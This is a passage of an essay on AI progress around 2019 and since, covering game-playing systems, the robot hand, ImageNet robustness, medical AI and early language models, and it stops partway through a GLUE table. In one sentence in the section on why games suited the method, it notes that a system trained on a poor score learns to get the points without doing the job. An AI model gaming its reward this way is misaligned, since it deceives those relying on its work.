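DeepMind said that AlphaStar had played the full game without restrictions, which was nearly true. The game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and the researchers did not retrain AlphaStar, so it played only on the four of the seven current maps that it had trained on. It also played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their test did not measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he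 could still spot some of its weaknesses.

An earlier version trained for 14 days, and HEXUS and The Next Web (2019) reported that each agent got up to about 200 years of play. The version in *Nature* trained twelve learning agents for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each agent. If those matches ran at normal speed, each agent got about 1,900 years of play.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one network. It learned without human games, playing 80 per cent of its matches against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It accumulated about 40,000 years of play in ten months, according to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz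 and colleagues, 2019).

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games the figure is 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

OpenAI had simplified Dota 2 more than DeepMind had simplified StarCraft II. Teams could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes, which allowed 6,188 different teams of five instead of about 168 million. OpenAI removed some items, and its engineers wrote the rules that decided which items the heroes bought. The system also received the state of the game as data, all at once, while people had to read the screen and click to see some details. With these limits, it is hard to say that OpenAI Five had mastered Dota 2 as people play it, though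 beating OG under them was still a considerable achievement.

### Small changes to a game

Most game-playing systems were tested on exactly the game they had practised. For their 2017 paper *Schema Networks*, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the robotics company Vicarious trained a deep reinforcement learning system on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They then moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, or put an obstacle in the middle of the screen, without retraining the system.

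Moving the paddle would hardly trouble a person, but it made the system's performance collapse. Vicarious's own program, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, did much better. But it had an easier start because the researchers identified the objects for it. Gary Marcus later used the result in his case against deep learning.

Researchers usually trained and tested a system on the same Atari game, so its scores could not show how well it would play levels it had never seen. To measure this, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released CoinRun in 2018, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates the levels, so the researchers could train a system on one set and test it on another. Systems trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. In December 2019 the team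 published Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels are also generated by software. In some of these, a system needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it played new ones about as well as those it had practised.

These experiments also give some support to the view that reinforcement learning can generalise. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels increased, and Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better. But the new levels belonged to the same game, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to a different one.

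In a challenge issued on 1 January 2020, Brooks asked for a Go program that could play a person, without retraining, on a board of 25 by 25 or even 18 by 18 lines instead of the usual 19 by 19. He also suggested changing the colours in the video game Quake III Arena. People would adapt easily, he wrote, but trained systems would "have to start from zero again".

He was right about DeepMind's Go programs as built, since their networks expected a board of one size. But another program could already handle the 18 by 18 board. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, used a single network trained on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. The 25 by 25 board would have been a better test of transfer because it was outside that range.

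Brooks also overstated the problem when he said that systems had to start from zero. Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game while OpenAI Five was in training, and OpenAI kept changing the network. Its engineers developed a technique they called surgery, which moved what the old network had learned into a new one. They used it more than twenty times, and moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

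This saved months, but it seems to have left the system weaker than a fresh start would have. OpenAI afterwards trained a new network on the final version of the game for two months, with about a fifth of the computing, and it beat OpenAI Five more than 98 per cent of the time. OpenAI Five could reuse its old learning only with engineering work and further practice, whereas a person who is told about a rule change can usually just carry on playing.

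### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

In October 2019, OpenAI published its work on a five-fingered robot hand that held a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained it entirely in simulation, where it had about 13,000 years of practice. The same practice on a real hand would have taken just as many years, and the researchers had already had to strengthen the real hand's tendons because they kept wearing out.

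A simulation never matches reality exactly, so a system trained in simulation is likely to fail in the real world. OpenAI dealt with this distribution shift by varying the simulation, in the hope that the real world would be just one more variation. Training started with a single virtual hand and cube, based on measurements of the real hand. Software widened the range of conditions whenever the system did well enough and narrowed it when the system did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the conditions of a particular trial.

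They tested the same idea on the vision system, which estimates the cube's position from camera images. Trained without variation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With variation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The large error without variation is the kind of failure Brooks expected if a video game were recoloured. Engineers could prevent it by adding variation to the training, at least for the kinds of change they had thought to include.

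An ordinary program called the Kociemba solver, not the network, worked out how to solve the puzzle and produced a list of moves. The network had to carry out each move with the fingers, by turning the top face or by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. In most of the tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured how far each face had turned.

OpenAI's main test used a scramble that needed 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps in all. This was about as hard as a scramble can be. To make the trials easier to set up, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which takes the same handling. They gave each system ten trials, and counted how often it completed half of the sequence and all of it. Akkaya and colleagues reported these results:

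| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Average steps completed | Half completed | All completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, several months | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic variation, several months, widest range | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
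| The same system as in the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

With only ten trials, two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The low figures for the full sequence also partly reflect its length, because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. If a hand succeeded at each step 96 per cent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete all 43 only 17 per cent of the time (0.96⁴³ ≈ 0.17). To finish nine sequences out of ten, it would have to succeed at about 99.8 per cent of the steps.

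Marcus complained publicly that the paper's title, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, was misleading, since the network had not learned to solve the puzzle, most of the tests used a cube with sensors, and the hand usually failed on a hard scramble. OpenAI had disclosed all of this in the paper, where it described the problem as sensing and control, not finding the solution. Marcus had a point about the title, which many people would take to mean that the network had worked out the solution itself. His complaint is weaker as a criticism of the research, because software had been able to solve the cube for decades and the hard part was handling it with robot fingers.

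The hand did show some ability to adapt. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they did not measure its performance. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, as the network stored information about the conditions in its memory. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

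But the researchers also found that a trained system could be fragile. A network from an earlier project had turned a block to a requested position an average of 18.8 times in a row, but after they updated the hand, its average fell to 4.0. The best new system, trained with a wider range of variation, managed 32 on the same task. The researchers achieved the transfer they wanted, from simulation to reality, but each network still did only one job.

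### Why games suited the method

Berner and colleagues suggested that their approach could succeed in any two-team contest that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. That is an ambitious claim about games, but it excludes nearly all ordinary work. A game program is already a perfect simulator of the game, and running another copy takes little computing power. A simulator of a city street or a hospital ward has to include people, and nobody knows how to simulate them accurately.

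Games also provide a clear reward. AlphaZero needed only the final result. In Dota 2 a win comes after about 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things such as collecting resources. Team members who knew the game chose these rewards, which were important for training. Defining a score for a good lesson or a fair legal settlement would be much harder, and a system trained on a poor score will learn to get the points without doing the job well.

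Self-play is also convenient because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the system always has a challenge of about the right difficulty that no one has to design. Most jobs have no opponent, so the increasingly hard tasks have to come from another source, such as the software OpenAI used to provide them for the robot hand.

Vinyals and colleagues compared StarCraft II to driverless cars, robotics and personal assistants, since all of them require quick decisions with incomplete information. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out how much harder it is to get training experience outside a game. AlphaStar could learn by losing games, whereas a car's mistakes can kill pedestrians, and a company that collects its data on real roads can gather it only in real time. In January 2020 Brooks described a similar complaint from other writers, that relevant data is plentiful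 in games, while real problems usually have little and people solve them by using what they know from elsewhere.

### What has changed since 2019

Superhuman Go programs had a serious weakness at Go itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Amateurs could beat the new program. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Researchers later tried three ways of defending KataGo, and newly trained attackers beat them all.

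KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but they rarely included positions of this kind. Its defeats therefore show that it failed to generalise within Go, even on the usual board and under the usual rules. They also support the caution of Vinyals and colleagues about opponents who can study a system and try again, since such opponents may find a weakness even in a system with a high average score against ordinary players.

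Single systems can now do many different tasks, but this does not mean they can transfer skill to new ones. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used one network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating specialised systems and people. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, came closer to transfer by following instructions in some video games it had not trained on, although DeepMind said it still struggled with long, complicated tasks.

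SIMA 2 was built around Gemini, Google's large language model, so it started each new game with general knowledge that AlphaZero never had. Game-playing systems can now transfer more of what they learn to new games than they could in 2019, but self-play alone did not produce this improvement. Systems such as SIMA 2 combine much larger networks with a different kind of training.

Methods derived from self-play have also spread to a few kinds of work that resemble games. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof used a method based on AlphaZero's to prove mathematical theorems in a formal language, where a computer can check every step and a correct proof counts as a win. This fits the explanation for the earlier successes, because mathematicians had found a way to check proofs quickly and exactly.

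Robots have advanced more by imitation than by self-play. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It had learned from people operating robots by remote control and from images and text on the web. The robot generalised more broadly than OpenAI's hand did, though it made mistakes and the company ran the tests itself.

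Later that year Brooks argued that robots that learn by watching people will not become dexterous, because video does not record what people's hands feel. He forecast that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040.

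## Image recognition and medical diagnosis

Unlike a game program, which practises in the game it will later play, an image recognition program learns from photographs that people have taken and labelled, and must then classify photographs from elsewhere. In the 2010s such programs scored higher than people on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, and one of the inventors of deep learning expected them to read medical scans better than doctors within a few years.

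### The ImageNet score and the human estimate

ImageNet's organisers ran a competition every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled pictures and then tried them on 100,000 others. A program made five guesses for each picture, and its error was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the label. The winners' errors fell quickly:

| Year | Winner's error |
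|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

In November 2019, Google researchers reported that a system called Noisy Student had an error rate of just under 2 per cent on a separate set of 50,000 ImageNet pictures used for development.

People usually compared these figures with a human error rate of 5.1 per cent, which came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the web page the organisers built for human annotators, which showed a picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs of each category. The first annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute and got 5.1 per cent wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong.

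In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94 per cent and called it the first published result to surpass people on this test. The difference from the first annotator's 5.1 per cent was too small to mean much, because with 1,500 pictures the annotator's true error could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower. Later winners had clearly lower error rates than 5.1 per cent. The team also warned that its result did not show that machines were better at recognising objects in general.

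GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, and the first annotator also made different kinds of mistake. More than a third of the annotator's errors involved telling apart similar animals, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog in ImageNet. Another quarter came from not realising that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet was good at telling dogs apart, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the annotator's errors. Programs therefore benefited in the comparison from specialised knowledge that most people have no reason to acquire.

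### New photographs of the same things

The mildest test of generalisation is to collect new pictures in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions for choosing them.

Every program tested did worse on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's first guess was right for 83 per cent of the old pictures and 72 per cent of the new ones. When it was allowed five guesses, its accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

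Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts. Let *L* be a program's error rate, *S* and *S*′ the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ the much larger populations of pictures from which the two sets came. Then

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)].

The last bracket is the luck of the draw, which with 10,000 pictures is only about one point either way. The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned their programs to the old test set over the years. If this were the main cause, the newest programs should have gained little on the new pictures, but they gained slightly more. Across all the programs, the relationship was close to

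new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, scored 56.5 per cent on the old pictures and 44.0 per cent on the new ones. The best program of 2018 beat it by 26.4 points on the old pictures and 28.2 points on the new ones. The progress of those years was therefore real, even though scores on the old pictures overstated the programs' accuracy.

That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations of pictures. Recht and colleagues built another set from only the pictures that workers most readily accepted as examples of a category. The programs did 2 points better on this set than on the original, which confirmed that small choices in selecting pictures mattered.

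Other researchers later explained part of the drop. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new pictures by the share of workers who accepted each one, but with so few workers per picture, some unclear pictures got a high share by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again, corrected for this, and estimated that only 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 points remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the drop to pictures that contain several objects, where a program can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture but is not the one in the label.

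These corrections probably do not remove the whole problem. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) accepted more than one label for a picture and tested five trained people as well as the programs. The people did equally well on the original and new test sets, while all the programs still did worse on the new one.

### Unusual positions and misleading textures

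Photographs on the web tend to show objects upright and where people expect them. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. Software randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, including 113 kinds that are also in ImageNet.

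On those 113 kinds of object, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, was right with its first guess only 29 per cent of the time. In a preliminary test, seven people were right about 95 per cent of the time. ResNet-152's accuracy varied by 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by 15 points between the best and worst rooms or camera angles. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the pictures taken in the most favourable conditions, most of the lost accuracy came back. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures of each kind raised its score to 50 per cent.

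*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) pointed out that ObjectNet has its own biases, because it contains only indoor objects that people own and can move. Many of the pictures also show other things in the background. Networks did better when researchers cropped the pictures to the object, but still did much worse than on ImageNet.

Neither test shows what the networks used to recognise things. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) examined this using pictures whose shape and surface texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, was 22.1 per cent.

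The researchers then trained the same kind of network on copies of ImageNet's pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture was no longer a useful clue. This network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. Its structure was unchanged, so the preference for texture had come from the training pictures. A network can do fairly well on ordinary ImageNet without learning shapes. One that could examine only patches of nine by nine pixels, far too small to contain the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its five guesses 70 per cent of the time.

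### How distribution shift lowers a score

All these results involve distribution shift, which also caused problems for driverless cars in rare situations on the road. If the background or texture helps predict the label in the training pictures, the network will use it, even if it has nothing to do with what the object is. Such a clue is called a shortcut, and language programs also relied on shortcuts.

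A simple calculation shows how a network can beat people on one test and fail badly on another. Suppose that a network recognises kettles 98 per cent of the time in kitchens and 50 per cent of the time elsewhere, while a person manages 95 per cent everywhere. If 97 per cent of the kettles in a test are in kitchens, the network's score is

0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.50 ≈ 0.97,

so it does better than the person. If only a quarter of the kettles in a second test are in kitchens, its score is

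0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.62.

The network is the same in both tests. It already had this weakness in the first test, but that test included too few difficult images of kettles for anyone to notice.

Hospitals face several kinds of shift. A new scanner changes how images look. A revised definition of a disease changes the correct diagnosis for the same image. Moving a system from a specialist clinic to a screening programme changes how common the disease is, which can make most of a good system's alarms false. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy people. If half of a clinic's patients have cancer, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where five women in 1,000 have cancer, it raises 4.5 correct alarms and 99.5 false ones for every 1,000 women, so only about 4 per cent are correct.

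In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the X-rays from one and about 1 per cent of those from the other, so the source of an X-ray was a good clue to the diagnosis. Networks could identify the source hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, the pneumonia detector scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

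### Image recognition since 2019

Barbu and colleagues had seen no sign that the gap between networks' scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing, and suggested that networks might need substantial changes to their structure. OpenAI narrowed the gap in 2021, mainly by changing the training. Its system CLIP learned from 400 million pictures on the web and the accompanying text, without ImageNet's labels. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, each identified 76 per cent of ImageNet's pictures correctly, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 33. Google's CoCa scored about 83 per cent on ObjectNet in 2022.

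The preference for texture also weakened. In 2023 Google tested a network with 22 billion adjustable connections on pictures like those of Geirhos and colleagues, and the network chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. These results suggest that deep learning had not reached its limit in image recognition by 2019. They don't show that size alone was enough, because CLIP used both much more data and a different kind of training.

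Robustness is still a problem in 2026. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), an artificial frosted-glass blur lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4 per cent. Researchers also still use ObjectNet. It is one of five tests in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which presents a method for steering networks away from misleading clues.

ImageNet has become a poor measure of progress. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected better labels and found that recent programs had improved much less than their official scores suggested. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined the 50,000 development pictures and concluded that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from several categories.

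Noisy Student's error on those pictures was under 2 per cent. If Volkov and colleagues are right, it must have got credit on at least a tenth of them for including ImageNet's wrong label among its five guesses. Some of those labels are only slightly wrong, such as one desert viper for another, but the highest scores of 2019 depended in part on reproducing ImageNet's mistakes.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined 1,892 ImageNet pictures that all 66 programs tested got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had the wrong label, and only 11 per cent showed a single, correctly labelled object. ImageNet scores could hardly have kept rising at their old rate, so their levelling off is weak evidence that programs had stopped getting better at recognising images.

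### IBM Watson for Oncology

The best-known medical AI of the decade did not read scans and owed little to deep learning. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched about 200 million pages of text for possible answers, and hundreds of separate programs then scored each candidate. One might check whether the dates fitted, and another whether the answer was the right type of thing. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, Watson calculated its confidence in an answer roughly as

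confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)).

IBM's Watson learned the weights *w* for its scores from old quiz questions and answered when its confidence was high enough. Engineers chose what each score measured, whereas a deep network learns which features of the data matter.

The day after the broadcast, IBM announced that it planned to bring the technology to medicine and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. From 2012 it worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on what became Watson for Oncology. The hospital's specialists taught the system which treatments they would choose for sample patients. Given a new patient's details, it sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid, and it listed supporting passages from the medical literature.

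IBM could check Watson against thousands of quiz questions with known answers, but the best treatment for a cancer patient is often uncertain, and doctors may need years to find out whether they chose well. For cancer care, the system mostly learned the preferences of one hospital's specialists, which did not always suit hospitals with other drugs, budgets and patients.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62m on a separate Watson project and stopped it before using it to treat patients. University auditors published the cost in February 2017. They criticised how the hospital had managed the contracts and took no position on the technology.

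That September, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the medical news outlet STAT that IBM had sold Watson for Oncology to dozens of hospitals around the world without a trial showing that it helped patients. Doctors at a Danish hospital had dropped it after agreeing with it in only about a third of cases. In 2018 the same reporters obtained internal documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test, the system had suggested a drug that can make bleeding worse for an invented patient with severe bleeding. Many of the patients in the training data were also invented, and the data included only 106 cases for ovarian cancer and 635 for lung cancer.

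One of IBM's favourable results came from a hospital group in India, where a panel of specialists agreed with Watson on 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. Such agreement is weak evidence that Watson was useful, since it does not show that patients live longer, and a system that always agrees with the doctors gives them nothing new. Watson might still have helped hospitals with no specialists, but IBM would have needed to test it there.

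IBM had spent about $4bn buying companies for its Watson Health division. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and several of its products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1bn. The products named in the announcement did not include Watson for Oncology.

The marketing for Watson for Oncology clearly claimed more than the evidence supported. One can infer very little from this case about the limits of deep learning, though someone following the news could easily have counted it as another failure of "AI".

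### Hinton's forecast and Google's breast-screening study

Reading scans looked like a much better job for deep learning, because hospitals have millions of them and often find out later which patients were ill. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's pioneers, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run over the edge of a cliff. According to Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, he thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

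On 1 January 2020, eleven days before the BBC published an article about an AI winter, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google published a study in *Nature*. They tested a deep-learning system on old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. They knew from later records which women had cancer.

There are two ways to be wrong in screening. A false positive is an alarm about a healthy woman, and a false negative is a missed cancer. Compared with the original readings, Google's system reduced the rate of both:

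| Country | Fall in false positives | Fall in false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Britain | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |

The British figures are smaller partly because the doctors there were harder to beat. Those figures come from comparing the system with the first of the two specialists who read each mammogram. The system was no worse than the second specialist or the two specialists' joint decision, but it was not clearly better than either. In a separate test on 500 American cases, it did better than all six participating radiologists.

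McKinney and colleagues also tested whether the system would work on a population it had not been trained on. They trained a version only on British mammograms, and when tested on American ones it still had a lower error rate than the American readings, by 3.5 percentage points for false positives and 8.1 for false negatives. This result is encouraging, but most of the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and all the American ones came from a single medical centre. The system also had not been used on patients awaiting results.

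In October 2020 *Nature* published a reply by Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues, who argued that nobody could check the results because Google had not released its code and had left out details needed to rebuild the system, such as some training settings. They did not claim that the results were wrong, but said the study had limited scientific value without the code and missing details.

McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and published more of the missing details. They said that much of their code depended on Google's internal tools and that most of the components were already freely available. The British data were open to researchers who applied for them. McKinney's team compared their system to a medical device or a drug, which developers do not normally give away, and argued that releasing it without restrictions could put patients at risk while legal liability was unsettled.

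The extra details answered part of the complaint. Caution about untested use on patients is reasonable, but outside researchers can run a system on their own mammograms without hospitals using it to treat people. Distribution shift makes such tests especially valuable, because a careful study at two or three sites may miss a problem that appears at the next.

A 2021 review by Karoline Freeman and colleagues in the *British Medical Journal* gave good reason for that concern. It looked at larger studies that compared AI systems with radiologists in screening programmes. Of 36 systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none was as accurate as two or more radiologists deciding together. Google's system was not typical of what hospitals could buy.

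### A randomised trial, and radiologists in 2026

Better evidence came from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women at random to screening with or without AI. The trial used a commercial program called Transpara to sort the mammograms by risk score (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with help from the program's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

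The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). There were 1.55 for every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the amount of reading by 44 per cent and detected 29 per cent more cancers (Kohli, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, 2026).

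The trial does not establish Kohli's further claim that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 per cent. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that the new method was no worse, and they succeeded. Finding more cancers at screening is probably a benefit, though some of the extra ones might never have caused harm.

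The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can do much of the second reader's work in one country's screening programme. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether AI could replace radiologists altogether.

Radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, and demand for them was growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The Neiman Institute, an American health policy research centre, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and expected about 47,000 by 2055. Yet few professions have adopted so much AI. About three quarters of the roughly 1,400 medical devices with AI that American regulators had authorised by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente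 il lavoro* (2026).

Spanish radiologists gave Xataka several reasons why the profession had survived. They combine a scan with the patient's history and symptoms, decide which findings matter, and take responsibility for the result. European law requires human supervision of AI in diagnosis. Better and faster scanning has also led other doctors to order more scans. One radiologist, Álvaro Palazón, said that for chest and bone X-rays in emergency departments, AI was now about as good as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist. It sometimes mistook a nipple for a possible tumour, and he thought it was creating more work than it saved.

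Hinton has since narrowed his claim, saying that he meant one task and not the whole profession, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim about the direction is reasonable, at least for mammograms. His advice about training was much worse than his forecast about the technology. Hospitals were eager to hire the American doctors who ignored it, started training as radiologists in 2016 and finished around 2021, the year by which he had expected machines to outperform radiologists.

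## Language models in 2019: high test scores and shallow understanding

Programs that process text improved rapidly in the two years before the BBC reported a plateau. In mid-2018 the best scored well below people on GLUE, the main test of language understanding, and a year later they scored above people. But when researchers examined how such programs reached their answers, they often found that the programs relied on shortcuts, as image recognition programs had.

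### How BERT and GPT-2 learned

A language model is a program that predicts words from other words. The two best known at the end of 2019 were BERT, which Google published in October 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Nobody had to label their training data, because the text already contains the words the model has to predict.

Both models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and revises the list in every layer, using information from other words. For word *i* it calculates three further lists: a query **q**ᵢ, a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ. The information it gathers for that word is

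**u**ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₘ / √*d*)

and *d* is the length of a key. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1, and a word whose key closely matches the query gets a large one. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the network can give "trophy" a large weight when it revises its numbers for "it".

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learned by filling in blanks in text from Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. Software picked 15 per cent of the words at random, and the network had to recover them from the words on both sides. The software blanked out most of the chosen words, but it replaced one in ten with a random word and left another one in ten unchanged, because the text BERT would later work on would have no blanks. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage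 followed another in the original text.

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, so it could use only the words that came before. For a text of *n* words, it calculates

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁),

and training adjusts the connections to make this probability high for real text. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explained, OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had rated well. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable connections, while the larger version of BERT had 340 million.

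Most users of BERT then fine-tuned it. They added a small output layer and continued training the whole network on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. This took an hour at most on one of Google's specialised processors. The network already contained a lot of information about English, so it needed far fewer labelled examples than a network that started from nothing. This was transfer between tasks, which the game-playing systems of the time almost entirely lacked. But each task still needed its own training and its own copy of the network.

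### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, which researchers released in 2018, averages the scores on nine tasks. One is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and another is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, recorded most of the rise in scores, and Google's paper on its T5 system, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), gives the last result:

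| System | Date | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
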